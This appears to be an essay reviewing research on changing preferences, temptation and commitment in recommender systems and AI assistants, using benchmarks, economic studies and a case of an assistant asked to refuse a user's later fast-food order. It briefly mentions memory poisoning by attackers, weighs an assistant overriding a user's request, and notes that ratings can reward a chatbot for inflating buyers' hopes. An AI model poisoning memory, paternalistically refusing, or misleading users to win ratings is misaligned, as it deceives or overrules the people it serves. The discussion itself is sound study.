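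Retrieval tools, which select parts of the history for the model to read, lowered scores. On questions about changed preferences, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 52.1% with the full history but between 40% and 43% with ten selected messages, whether a tool picked the most relevant or the most recent. A message about a promotion rarely mentions conversational style, so a search for the user's preferred style will not find it. Keyword search found the conversation about the life event less often than random selection would have. With Mem0, a tool that builds up memories as conversations arrive, GPT-4.1 scored about 20%, roughly the same as with the full history.

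*CAPTURE* (2026) evaluates a memory system designed to distinguish real preference changes from false memories planted by an attacker. The evaluation uses HorizonBench, but with different measures. Simply retrieving recent messages scored 0.79 for revising beliefs and 0.58 for resolving contradictions, while the new system scored 0.78 and 0.72. Favoring recent messages may therefore be enough when the latest evidence is clear, but not when a system has to work out which of two conflicting statements still holds.

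In HorizonBench, a language model decided how each event changed each simulated user, a limitation that better models cannot overcome. A real person might become a chief executive and still love Socratic discussion. When three people saw the old preference and the conversation about the event, the majority chose the intended new preference in 87% of 60 cases. That is high enough to make the test meaningful, but it also means some of the "correct" answers are debatable.

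*VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2026) tests whether assistants can act on changing preferences. Its 56 simulated users order deliveries, visit local businesses and book travel, and they gain, lose or change preferences between tasks. The assistant can detect these changes only from conversations and records of what the users browse, order and review. With the full history, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 50% of tasks on average and 34% of tasks in all four attempts. Its average fell to 45% when it relied on its own notes and to 43% with retrieval. Some weaker models did better with memory tools, perhaps because they handled long histories poorly.

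In *VitaBench 2.0*, average performance fell as users' histories grew. Even when the researchers gave models the users' true preferences, the best model families scored only 51 to 53%. Perfect tracking would therefore raise these scores only modestly, because the models also often fail to apply preferences they are given. The leaderboard dates from May 2026, so it leaves out the newest models.

### Following an impulse

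Better tracking helps if a person's preferences have drifted, because their latest choices are usually the best evidence of what they want now. But if the person is giving in to temptation, better tracking makes the reward model follow the impulse more closely.

Suppose A is cooking at home, B is takeout, and a takeout place opened downstairs in July. The person still plans every morning to cook but gives in four evenings out of five. Their log is the same as before. With a γ of 0.7, the model switches to B and starts suggesting takeout at dinnertime. With a γ of 0.9, it sticks with A, which matches the person's plans better, but only because it is slow to adapt. If the person kept giving in for another year, this model would recommend takeout too.

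Some temptations produce no change to track. If someone has always planned to eat fruit and always taken chocolate, every value of γ gives the same answer, chocolate. Separating short-term from long-term preferences, as HyperTrace does, doesn't help either, because a temptation that recurs every evening looks like a long-term preference.

A model could instead track choices made for now separately from choices made for later. If the morning plans changed along with the evening orders, that would suggest drift rather than temptation, as with the snacks. But if only the evening orders changed, the model would have two current preferences, and someone would still have to decide which to serve. Also, few logs contain enough advance choices for this method. On a video app, for example, nearly every click is a choice about what to watch right now.

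## Do viewing and click logs overstate what people want?

Online DVD rental left a record of choices made both in advance and on the spot. Customers ranked the films they wanted, the company mailed the discs a few at a time, and customers then chose which of the discs at home to watch first.

### Films people rent and put off watching

*Highbrow Films Gather Dust* (Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman, 2009) examined whether people put off films they feel they should watch. It used four months of records from Quickflix, an Australian rental company whose customers paid a flat monthly fee to keep three discs at a time, with no late fees. The records covered 101,545 rentals by 4,474 customers. A group of 145 American volunteers rated 500 films in the catalogue on how much long-term value they offered (the "should" rating) and how much immediate enjoyment (the "want" rating). The "should" rating minus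 the "want" rating was high for documentaries and low for comedies and horror. A statistical model estimated scores for the other films from features such as genre and age.

Suppose a customer rents a documentary, then an action film, and returns the action film first. People return films out of order for many reasons, so the researchers compared how often it happened with different pairs of films. Customers returned the second film first 13.3% of the time when the first was more of a "should" than the second, and 11.3% of the time when the first was more of a "want". Customers also kept highbrow films longer. The model predicts that the same person would keep *Kokoda Frontline*, a 1942 war documentary, about a day and a half longer than *Alien vs. Predator*.

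Present bias predicts this pattern, but the difference is small. Most reversals must have other causes, since customers reversed nearly as many pairs in the opposite direction. The true effect may be somewhat larger, because some customers had probably watched the first film before the second arrived and so could not reverse the order.

Customers may also have been saving documentaries for an evening when they were in the mood for one. Milkman and colleagues reply that people would have no reason to stop doing this if it were sensible, yet the difference in how long customers kept the two kinds of film shrank as they rented more. That is reasonable evidence, but experience could also teach people to predict their moods. When the researchers surveyed 121 people who had returned films in this order, 64.5% said the "want" film was more appealing when the time came, which is as consistent with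 a passing mood as with temptation.

The records are even less informative about individuals. In separate analyses of 3,915 customers, 55% tended to keep "should" films longer, although about half would do so by chance.

### How much phone use do people not want?

In *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song used a 2020 experiment to estimate how much use was unwanted. About 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers randomly assigned two treatments, and some people received both and some neither.

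The first treatment let people set daily time limits on each app, starting the next day. In most cases they could not override a limit immediately. Setting limits was optional and earned them nothing, but 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept them until the final weeks. Use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, participants were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three more weeks. This demand for limits is better evidence of temptation than the DVD reversals, because someone whose moods merely vary would rather keep their options open.

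The second treatment paid people $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks, and they cut it by 56 minutes a day. In the three weeks after the payments ended, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than people who were never offered the payments, and in the next three weeks 12 minutes less. The lasting reduction suggests that using these apps is partly a habit.

The researchers combined both results in a model. When a person decides in advance, *x* minutes of use have some value to them. In the moment, temptation adds a further γ*x*. Past use also builds up a stock of habit *s*, which makes further use more appealing:

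s(t+1) = ρ(s(t) + x(t))

Here ρ is the share of the stock that carries over to the next period. Temptation raises today's use, which adds to the stock and raises tomorrow's use. The model implies that without self-control problems, people would use the apps 48 minutes (31%) less per day. The experiment measured the 22 minutes directly. The other 26 come from assuming that the effect would build up as habits faded, and depend on details such as how quickly habits decay.

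If 48 minutes is 31% of a person's use, the total is about 155 minutes, of which they would have chosen 107 in advance. A log of minutes would then overstate what they wanted by about 45%. The participants had volunteered, and the surveys walked them through setting limits that matched their ideal use, so offering the feature alone would probably have had less effect. But adjusting the sample to resemble the American population made the estimate larger. The experiment also predates much of the growth of short-form video.

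Individuals differ widely from the average. A later brief, *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), estimates that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. Cutting everyone's logged minutes by 31% would therefore correct some logs far too much and others far too little.

Overuse also doesn't always distort a recommender's ranking. If temptation added the same amount to every video's reward, a reward model would still rank the videos correctly and would only overrate watching compared with closing the app. The ranking goes wrong when some videos are more tempting than others that offer the same benefit.

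### How longer sessions can leave people worse off

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model a person browsing a feed as two systems. After each item, the reflective system wants to continue with probability *q*, so it wants 1/(1 − *q*) items on average. Until it has had enough, each item is worth *v* on average, and spending the same time on something else (the outside option) is worth *W*, so the person gains *v* − *W* per item.

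Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing and cost the person *W* each. But after each item, the impulsive system takes over with probability *p* and goes straight on to the next one. The person can leave only when it doesn't, which adds an average of *p*/(1 − *p*) unwanted items. This gives

average length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The person foresees all this and never opens the app if their average welfare would be negative. The table uses *v* = 4 and *W* = 1.

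| Feed | p | q | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Average length | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Holds interest longer | 0.5 | 0.8 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 14 |
| Harder to put down | 0.8 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Harder still | 0.857 | 0.5 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 0 |

Suppose an engineer tests the second and third feeds against the original. Both double the average session length, but one nearly triples the person's welfare and the other cuts it by more than half. The engineer couldn't tell them apart from the full distribution of session lengths either, because swapping *p* and *q* doesn't change it.

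If the engineer keeps raising *p* because sessions keep getting longer, the engineer eventually reaches the last row, where the person gains nothing from the app. With *p* at 0.9, the person would expect nine unwanted items and a welfare of −3, so they would quit. Logged engagement would rise steadily and then drop to zero.

A short survey could distinguish the second feed from the third. Kleinberg and colleagues show that in long enough sessions, welfare rises with length if *q* is larger than *p* and falls if *p* is larger. With the numbers in the table, a ten-item session is worth about 24 on average in the second feed. In the third, average welfare peaks at three or four items, and a ten-item session is worth only about 0.3. They also suggest asking people how long they had wanted to stay, because the time they spent beyond that measures *p*. Similarly, Ahmed and colleagues found that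 running past the intended time predicts regret better than session length does. Both methods rely on people's later judgments, and whether those deserve this trust is a separate question.

The model is simple and assumes that people know what to expect from the app and that items don't change during a session. It shows that longer sessions can accompany lower welfare, but not how often this happens.

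### Engagement can mislead without temptation

Even when *p* is 0, longer sessions can be worse for people. They watch two items and gain 6 from a feed with *v* = 4 and *q* = 0.5, but watch five items and gain only 5 from a feed with *v* = 2 and *q* = 0.8. For example, a long series of instructional videos could be worse for someone than one short video that answers their question.

*The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models people who always choose what they like best. On each visit, a platform offers a person two items, and the person takes one or leaves. Popular items appeal moderately to everyone, while niche items delight a few people and slightly bore the rest. If the people who love niche items are rare enough, the platform gets the most clicks by offering only popular items, but then it never learns who those people are.

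Besbes and colleagues compare this with a policy that starts by offering one item of each kind and stops offering niche items if the person's choices suggest they don't care for them. For a platform that values the future almost as much as the present, the second policy raises people's welfare by 53% and lowers engagement by only 0.12%. These figures come from a theoretical model, but they show how a log can understate what people want, because it contains no clicks on things the platform never offered.

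### Separating enrichment from temptation

Session length cannot tell a recommender which items are tempting. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, give each item two values for each person. Enrichment is the benefit they get from it, and temptation is its immediate pull. When choosing, the person picks the option with the highest score:

score = λ × enrichment + (1 − λ) × temptation

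The options include doing something else, such as using another app or going to bed. One of the researchers rented *Lawrence of Arabia*, returned it unwatched after four months, and finally saw it on a 15-hour flight, where there was little else to do.

The table shows invented values for someone with a λ of 0.25.

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long documentary | 8 | 2 | 3.5 |
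| Popular science show | 5 | 6 | 5.75 |
| Cat videos | 1 | 9 | 7 |
| Scrolling through another app | 0 | 6 | 4.5 |

If the platform recommends the documentary, the person scrolls through the other app instead and gains nothing. The science show is tempting enough that they choose it over the app, so recommending it gives them an enrichment of 5. Adding cat videos to the list lowers that to 1, although in standard models an extra option never makes a person worse off. If the alternative is studying for an exam, with an enrichment of 9 and a temptation of 1, studying scores only 3. Any of the platform's three items would then draw the person away from studying, which is better for them, so the platform should recommend nothing.

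The method estimates the two values by comparing clicks with ratings. It assumes that enrichment counts for more when people rate something than when they choose it. Armstrong and Mindermann consider normative assumptions of this kind unavoidable. This one is plausible, though a film can also get a high rating because it was fun.

Anwar and colleagues tested the method on samples from MovieLens, a collection of 32 million film ratings. MovieLens doesn't record which films people were offered or turned down, so the researchers treated the order of the ratings as the order of viewing and used their own recommender to fill in the films each person might have been offered. They also assumed that temptation had no effect on ratings. In 50 simulated rounds of viewing, their method gave people more enrichment than ranking films by ratings or by clicks.

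The simulated viewers behaved as the model assumes, so the test can't show that real viewers do. "Temptation" in these data means anything that makes the reconstructed choices differ from the ratings. A film that someone rates highly but watches late may lack immediate appeal, but it may also be hard to find, or the person may have only recently heard of it. The result shows that the method could help if the model is right, but it doesn't show how tempted people are.

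### Ranking feeds by what people say they want

Platforms can also ask people what they want to see. Anwar and colleagues describe a Twitter experiment by Smitha Milli and coauthors that compared political tweets selected for engagement with those selected by stated preference. People were more satisfied with the tweets selected by stated preference and felt fewer negative emotions. The tweets selected for engagement also contained more antisocial content.

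*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) studied Americans aged 18 to 24 who get news from social media. Participants had one minute to scroll through eight real Facebook posts and react to them as they normally would. They then saw eight new posts of the same kinds and divided ten coins among them according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to reliable sources than to unreliable ones, but engaged with both about equally.

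In interviews, the same people built an ideal feed for an imaginary user from 15 posts. Their rankings were less similar to a ranking by total engagement than random rankings were, and put more trustworthy sources near the top. The feeds mixed political views about as much as the engagement ranking did, which weighs against the common worry that ranking by stated preference would show people only opinions they share. This evidence is limited, because the 15 posts had been chosen to be politically varied.

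The analysis covers only 20 people, whom the researchers selected because their coins and reactions disagreed. Of the 38 people who reached this selection step, 34 showed such a disagreement, but the test was easy to meet. A person qualified by reacting to unreliable content of a kind to which they had given at most one coin, and with ten coins for eight posts, the average was only 1.25 coins per post. The engagement ranking also came from the reactions of Facebook users in general, so the interviews didn't compare a person's ideals with that person's own behavior.

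Real platforms rank by more than engagement. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) reproduces a simplified scoring formula that multiplies the predicted probability of a share by 10, a comment by 3, a like by 1 and clickbait by −10, then adds the results. Considering only shares and clickbait, a post with a 30% chance of a share and a 50% chance of being clickbait would score 3 − 5 = −2. Such penalties remove some of what people click on but don't value, though they apply the same standard to everyone.

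### Ideals, appearances and leisure

People give up nothing when they allocate coins in a survey, so their choices can reflect the reader they would like to be, or the one they want researchers to see. Kim and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by having people design a feed for someone else. But those feeds may reflect what people think others ought to read, which isn't necessarily what they want themselves. A DVD queue is somewhat better evidence, because a documentary takes up one of the three places for DVDs at home. The phone limits are better still, since people accepted real restrictions and would have given up money to keep them.

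People may also have no settled preference until someone asks. Brown imagines a lawyer who discovers that she wants to be a painter only after a colleague asks whether she always expected to practice law. Her answer is sincere, but the question partly produced it. But Brown also distinguishes what people want from what they want to want, and a click shows only the first.

Much phone use is probably leisure that people are happy with. In the survey before the phone experiment, about 42% wanted no change in their phone use, and only 19% said their phones made their lives worse. The payments to cut back raised participants' well-being by just 0.09 standard deviations, mostly because they could concentrate better, with no clear effect on happiness or anxiety. Allcott and colleagues put the cost of overuse at about $20 billion a year across American social media users. That is much less than the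 yearly benefit they cite for Americans from a single platform, which is $50 billion to $300 billion or more.

A recommender that treated all impulsive viewing as a mistake could therefore make people worse off. Kleinberg and colleagues consider feeds in which items that are harder to put down are also more enjoyable. Suppose that *q* = 0.5, *W* = 1 and the value of an item is 2 + 2*p*. With *p* at 0, people watch two items and gain 2. With *p* at 0.5, they watch one item more than they meant to, but gain 3 because everything they watch is better. At 0.75, they watch three unwanted items and their gain drops back to 2. The best feed for them sometimes keeps them watching longer than they planned.

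## Should an assistant hold a person to an earlier plan?

In the example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. One evening she asks it for fast food anyway. The assistant cannot stay neutral, because it has to favor either her earlier request or her current one.

Some invented numbers make the main positions easier to compare. Alice has a β of 0.6, so when she decides on the spot, a later health benefit counts for only 60% of its full value. As with the snacks earlier, β does not affect her ranking when she decides a week ahead, so the table leaves it out of the week-ahead column.

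| Dinner | Enjoyment tonight | Later health benefit | Value when planning ahead | Value tonight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast food | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Cooking at home | 2 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Grilled chicken bowl, delivered | 5 | 3 | 8 | 6.8 |

Suppose at first that Alice considers only fast food and cooking. She plans to cook because she values cooking at 7 and fast food at 6. Later she wants fast food because she then values it at 6 and cooking at 5.

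### Judging welfare without present bias

O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015) argue in *Present Bias* for judging a person's welfare by "long-run utility", which means setting β to 1. By that measure, cooking beats fast food by 7 to 6, so the assistant should refuse. One argument for this approach is that Alice ranks the two dinners the same way on every day except the one when she is about to eat, and it seems odd to let that one day's ranking decide.

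Economists had earlier used a Pareto criterion, which calls a change an improvement only if the person would not object to it at any time. O'Donoghue and Rabin report that this criterion and long-run utility often agree, and conjecture that long-run utility will prove the best single criterion. They also advise checking whether a conclusion holds under other criteria. The conclusion here does not hold under the Pareto criterion, because tonight's Alice objects to the refusal and the earlier Alice objects to the order.

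Long-run utility doesn't always favor the earlier self, though. In *Internalities and Paternalism*, Rasmusen (2012) distinguishes long-run utility from a "precommitment criterion", which gives the first self whatever it would commit to, and objects that this criterion makes the first self a dictator. Someone could commit to climbing Everest without oxygen next year just to boast about it at a party tonight. Alice might have given her instruction for a similar reason, to feel virtuous on the way home from the doctor. Setting β to 1 also removes the extra weight on that feeling.

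The criterion also does not hold Alice to a plan that no longer suits her. If her doctor has told her the health problem is gone, the benefit of cooking might fall from 5 to 1. Cooking would then be worth 3 in the long run and fast food 6, so the assistant should place the order. The assistant therefore needs to know why Alice changed her mind, which it cannot tell from her request alone.

### Counting only choices that don't conflict

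Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, try to avoid deciding which self is right. They call one option unambiguously better than another if the person never chooses the second when both are available. They treat the time of choice as an "ancillary condition", something that can affect a choice without being part of what the person gets. Alice picks cooking when she chooses in advance but fast food when she chooses tonight, so neither is unambiguously better, and the criterion gives the assistant no guidance.

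Alice told the assistant which of her choices to follow, but Bernheim and Rangel argue that this doesn't settle the matter. She has to give that instruction before the meal, at the same distance from temptation as when she made her original plan, so it can't show whether distance improves her judgment. Some people would say that distance protects her from lapses of self-control, while others would say that she can properly appreciate a meal only when it is in front of her. Appealing to a still earlier choice would raise the same question.

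The criterion is more useful once the chicken bowl is available. Alice prefers the bowl to both other dinners, whether she decides in advance or tonight. If only those two occasions count, the bowl is unambiguously better, and the assistant can suggest it without favoring her plan or her request. Whenever a plan and a request conflict, it is sensible for the assistant to look for such an option first.

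The criterion rarely gives an answer for long-term plans. Bernheim and Rangel prove that for a β-δ discounter, plan X is unambiguously better than plan Y only if X still wins when its rewards are multiplied by β once for each period of delay and Y's later rewards are multiplied by β only once. With daily periods, a β of 0.95 and a δ of 1, a reward 30 days away counts for 21% of its value in X and 95% in Y. The comparison is this uneven because a long enough series of decisions, each with a small temptation, can lead a person far from a plan they prefer. Bernheim and Rangel accept that the criterion may help with short-term procrastination but not with retirement saving.

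They would also let an analyst exclude choices based on a misunderstanding. American visitors to London sometimes step in front of traffic because they look the wrong way, but this doesn't mean they want to be hit. If Alice ordered a fried dish believing it was grilled, the assistant could ignore that choice, but tonight she knows what she is ordering.

Another proposal is to count only choices in which a person settles a whole plan at once. With ordinary saving and spending, this favors the plan that looks best at the start, which is close to what the long-run criterion recommends if the first period is short. But this gives only a weak reason to let Alice's preferences in January overrule her preferences in July. The proposal favors the first self mainly because later selves cannot choose what happened before them, so their choices cannot show what they think of it.

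### Is there a consistent Alice underneath?

Many economists would say that the assistant should do what Alice would choose if she had full information, unlimited reasoning power and perfect self-control. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) deny that people must have such preferences. They argue that this approach treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and that psychology gives no reason to believe such an agent exists.

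They imagine Joe, who takes cake or fruit depending on which the cafeteria displays more prominently. They also imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but makes no errors of reasoning and has perfect self-control. He knows exactly how much pleasure the cake would bring and how much good the fruit would do. These facts may still not determine which is better overall. If they don't, he makes no mistake by following his inclination toward whichever is displayed more prominently. His self-control doesn't settle the choice, because it only helps him act on a judgment he has already made.

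The same may be true of Alice. She can weigh pleasure against health in more than one way, and the way she weighs them when planning isn't obviously the correct one. Even plans made calmly depend on circumstances. In the experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, people who chose next week's snack in the late afternoon picked unhealthy ones more often than people who chose after lunch, even when the delivery time was the same. Infante and colleagues note that the inconsistency doesn't show whether the apple or the chocolate bar is the rational choice.

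If they are right, the assistant can't justify refusing by claiming to know what Alice really wants. As one alternative, they suggest respecting people's choices without looking for consistent preferences behind them, which gives the assistant no reason to overrule tonight's request. But they are less skeptical about drug users who repeatedly try to quit and fail, for whom a model of two conflicting systems may be reasonable. If Alice has tried for years to stop eating fast food, her case is closer to the drug users' than to Joe's.

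*The econ within or the econ above* argues that we can search for a person's underlying preferences without assuming an inner agent. The search can rest on structural rationality, a standard for whether someone's attitudes fit together, rather than on a claim about hidden reasoning. This answers the complaint about psychology, but it doesn't settle Alice's case, because she could make her attitudes coherent either by giving up fast food or by caring less about her health.

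### Do plans have authority of their own?

Defenders of resolute choice, such as the philosophers Edward McClennen and Richard Holton, think that having made a plan can make it rational to carry it out. Holton describes a resolution as an intention a person forms to withstand desires they expect to have. If Alice reconsiders her resolution whenever she is hungry, it is useless, because temptation also affects her judgment about what is best. So it can be reasonable for her not to reconsider. Resolute people can also do better by their own standards, as the resolute agent did in the gym example.

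Critics answer that deciding to do something doesn't by itself create a reason to do it. Otherwise people could make any foolish act reasonable by resolving to do it. Holton's view avoids much of this problem because it concerns when to reconsider a resolution, and it allows a person to drop one when circumstances change in relevant ways. Alice made her plan to get her through moments like hunger on a Tuesday evening, so that hunger isn't a reason to reconsider it, but the doctor's good news could be.

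The theory is about how Alice should treat her own plans, and it does not by itself show that someone else should enforce them. Her original instruction partly supports enforcement, because she asked for it. The table compares what each view implies when the only dinner options are fast food and cooking.

| View | She is giving in to temptation | Her health problem is gone |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run utility | Refuse | Place the order |
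| Bernheim and Rangel's criterion | No ranking | Place the order |
| Respecting choices without underlying preferences | Place the order | Place the order |
| Resolute choice, if others may enforce a plan | Refuse | Place the order |

The views differ only on temptation. Once the health problem is gone, Alice would choose fast food over cooking whether she decided in advance or tonight, so even Bernheim and Rangel's criterion ranks fast food first. No view in the table requires the assistant to hold her to a plan that no longer has a purpose.

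### What does asking for commitment reveal?

An assistant has more reason to enforce Alice's instruction if she gave it because she knows how she behaves when hungry. O'Donoghue and Rabin warn that what looks like a commitment may only be a wrong prediction. Someone who keeps paying extra for small packs of snacks may want to limit how much they eat at home, or may wrongly expect each time not to want more. Similarly, Alice may have asked the assistant to refuse because she thought she would never want fast food again.

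In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019) offered 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest a choice between $80 unconditionally and $80 only if they went to the gym at least a certain number of times in the next four weeks. The conditional offer never pays more, so choosing it looks like a wish to put pressure on oneself. When the target was 8 visits, 64% chose it, compared with 49% for 12 visits and 32% for 16.

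The researchers also offered $80 on condition that people went *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times, and 27 to 34% accepted. Carrera and colleagues report in a later version of the abstract that about half of those who took a contract to go more also took one to go less, though hardly anyone could want to be pushed in both directions. The researchers think many people misjudged what the offers were worth. They found evidence against two simpler explanations, that participants had confused the two kinds of contract or had stopped paying attention. They say perceived social pressure may also have played a part. Embarrassment about turning down a healthy goal could explain some of the demand for contracts to go more, but it doesn't explain the demand for contracts to go less very well.

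A different measure gave better evidence of self-knowledge. Someone who expects to go 8 times should value an extra $1 per visit at about $8. If they would pay more than that for the incentive, they presumably value being motivated to go more often. On average, participants placed a value of $1.78 to $3.00 per visit on increasing their own attendance, so they had some awareness of their self-control problems. But this measure did not predict who took the contracts.

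Before making any of these offers, Carrera and colleagues told some randomly chosen participants how often they had been to the gym and that members tend to overestimate their future visits. This made people more aware of their problem but less likely to take a contract to go more. That makes sense if they had been too confident, because someone sure of reaching 12 visits sees little risk in the contract, while someone more realistic sees a good chance of losing $80.

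The contracts did increase visits, by 3.5 over the four weeks among participants randomly assigned to the 12-visit condition. Yet the researchers estimate that people who chose contracts lost the equivalent of $8 to $19 each on average, depending on the target. Many missed the target and lost the money. Others put off going and then crammed in visits at the end. A simple payment for each visit would have achieved the same increase more efficiently. The loss estimates depend on a model in which the average β is 0.55 and people believe it is 0.84, but the finding that many people missed their targets does not depend on that model.

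*When Commitment Fails* describes a similar result for saving. Low-income clients chose their own savings plan and the penalty for breaking it. Average savings rose substantially, but 55% of clients defaulted and lost money, possibly because they chose penalties too weak to keep them to the plan. Behavior can therefore improve on average even when most of the people who committed lose out.

The phone limits in the experiment by Allcott and colleagues were more encouraging, because most people kept them after trying them. A plan that someone renews after trying it is better evidence of self-knowledge than one they have just made.

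### Binding a later self in psychiatry

Advance directives in psychiatry offer a stronger case for siding with the earlier self. Someone with bipolar disorder may know from experience that during a manic episode they refuse treatment and spend their savings. While well, they can use a self-binding directive, or Ulysses contract, to ask clinicians to treat them in a future episode even if they object. Dutch law provides for such directives, although a judge must still authorize the treatment. In a 2021 survey by Tania Gergel and colleagues, 82% of 565 respondents with bipolar disorder supported the idea. Most supporters explained that illness distorts their thinking.

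These directives apply when people other than the patient judge that the patient has lost the capacity to make the decision. They don't assume that earlier selves generally outrank later ones. Alice is hungry, but she can still understand and weigh what she is doing. An assistant is also badly placed to judge capacity from a few messages.

A closer parallel would be someone with bipolar disorder who asks an assistant to hold any large bank transfer during an episode and to contact their sister. The assistant has much better grounds to follow that instruction than to refuse Alice a burger, because the person has identified a serious harm and someone who can check what is happening.

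Advance plans can also help without binding anyone. An advance statement records what a patient would want in a crisis, and clinicians can generally depart from it. In 2016, Mark de Jong and colleagues combined four trials of these statements and found that the statements reduced the risk of compulsory admission by 23%. The benefit may come partly from the conversation that produces the plan.

### What developers ask of assistants

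Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, the assistant should give weight to a user's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests. It should also respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, and lean toward autonomy when a legal activity endangers only the person asking. Reliance on the assistant is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it.

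The same document says that later instructions usually take precedence over earlier ones. One exception is when a user sets up a game whose rules determine how the assistant should treat their later messages. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec also let a later instruction replace a conflicting earlier one from the same user. By default, then, Alice would get her fast food. But her original instruction, like the game's rules, was meant to govern later messages, and she could reasonably expect the assistant to at least mention it.

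Asking what someone would endorse on reflection leaves open which self should do the reflecting. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, examines a similar test for nudges, which are changes in how a choice is presented that steer people without removing options. The test is whether people would judge themselves better off afterward if they reflected without errors or biases. In one example, a nudge would lead someone to save £200 a month for retirement instead of £140. Whether they would approve depends on whether ideal reflection removes their strong preference for the present, and theorists disagree about whether that preference is irrational. A developer who relies on reflective endorsement also needs to decide whether ideal reflection removes it.

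Pettigrew also points out that a person can be glad about a choice and still object to how someone brought it about. Alice might be pleased tomorrow that she ate well but annoyed that her assistant refused her, and asking her only about the dinner would miss the annoyance.

The assistant's owner may also have interests, such as a commission on food orders. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) discusses giving some AI systems the duties that lawyers and trustees owe to the people they serve. For example, a trustee with several beneficiaries must balance their interests without favoritism or self-interest, though not necessarily equally. If a developer applied this duty to Alice's time-slices, the assistant could favor either one for a good reason, but not because its food orders earn the owner more commission.

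### Delays, exits and calm moments

A cooling-off delay lets Alice cancel her rule whenever she likes, but the cancellation takes effect only the next day. Tonight she is therefore deciding about tomorrow's dinner, and β reduces the value of both options. Cooking is worth 0.6 × 7 = 4.2 to her and fast food 0.6 × 6 = 3.6, so she keeps the rule. If the health benefit has fallen to 1, cooking is worth only 1.8 and she cancels. The delay prevents impulsive cancellations but allows those that reflect a real change of mind, and the assistant doesn't have to tell the two apart.

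The right delay depends on how her impatience works. If she is impatient only about the immediate moment, as O'Donoghue and Rabin believe, a few hours may be enough. If she discounts hyperbolically, she may need days. A delay hurts her when she has a good reason to change the plan at once, such as an unexpected birthday dinner, so the rule needs an exception for events she didn't foresee. She could misuse the exception, but she would at least have to give a reason.

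Hunger could also make fast food look better for tomorrow, as it did for people choosing next week's snacks in the late afternoon, so the assistant could ask again after lunch the next day before cancelling the rule for good. Alice's answer after lunch isn't automatically the true one, but if it matches the answer she gave when hungry, the conflict has largely disappeared and the assistant can follow it.

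Commitments that Alice can revoke are safer than ones with financial penalties, because people often break their commitments and lose money, as both the gym and the savings experiments show. If Alice gets around the assistant's refusal by opening another app, she loses only a minute. But being so easy to get around also limits what a refusal can achieve, and an assistant that lectures her may just lead her to order elsewhere.

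A commitment can also offer something to the self it restrains. Rasmusen describes a proposal for voluntary smoking licenses, under which a person's later self would face high cigarette taxes but receive a lump sum large enough to leave it better off overall. With the chicken bowl, Alice similarly gives up the fast food but still gets a dinner she prefers tonight.

Much of the difficulty arises because Alice never said what should happen if she changed her mind. When she gives the instruction, the assistant could ask whether she wants a reminder, a delay or a refusal, and when the rule should expire. If she chooses a delay of a few hours, the assistant can reasonably hold her to it. Without such an agreement, it should remind her of the plan, suggest the bowl, and place the order if she still wants it. The next afternoon, it could ask whether she wants to keep the rule and what it should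 do the next time she asks to break it.

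## Is later regret better evidence than the choice?

Suppose Alice gets her fast food, and the next afternoon her assistant asks whether she is glad she ordered it. Her answer may seem better evidence of what she wants than the order itself, because she is no longer hungry and knows how she felt after the meal. How much weight a reward model should give her answer depends on what has changed since she ordered.

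### Two meanings of regret

"Regret" can mean a person's later judgment of a choice, but it is also a technical term in reward learning for how far a choice falls short of the best one available at the time. We call this quantity the *shortfall* to avoid confusion.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) introduced a preference model based on the shortfall. It applies when people compare two short stretches of behavior, such as two clips of a car driving toward a goal. The usual assumption is that people tend to prefer the clip with the higher total reward. Under the "regret preference model", they tend to prefer the clip with the better decisions. Let V(s) be the most reward one can expect from state s onward, and Q(s, a) the reward one can expect after taking action a there and then acting as well as possible. The shortfall of a clip is

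Σ (V(s_t) − Q(s_t, a_t))

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) gives an example in which two stretches of behavior both earn −2, but one has a shortfall of 4. These numbers fit, say, a car that starts five steps from its goal and loses a point with every step. It loses 2 points whether it takes two steps toward the goal or two steps away. But if it starts with two steps away, it loses at least 9 points over the whole trip instead of 5. Most people would prefer the stretch in which the car drives toward the goal, and the regret preference model fits real people's comparisons better than the usual model does.

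The two meanings can come apart completely. A sensible bet has a shortfall of zero even if the person loses and regrets it bitterly.

### What the later self knows

The best argument for trusting regret is that the person has by then seen how the choice turned out. Someone who buys a television because a chatbot said it had 8K resolution can rate the advice when the conversation ends or after the television arrives. The earlier rating depends on how good the buyer expects the television to be, and much of the information behind that expectation came from the chatbot. Training on such ratings therefore rewards the chatbot for raising people's hopes, even if the product disappoints them.

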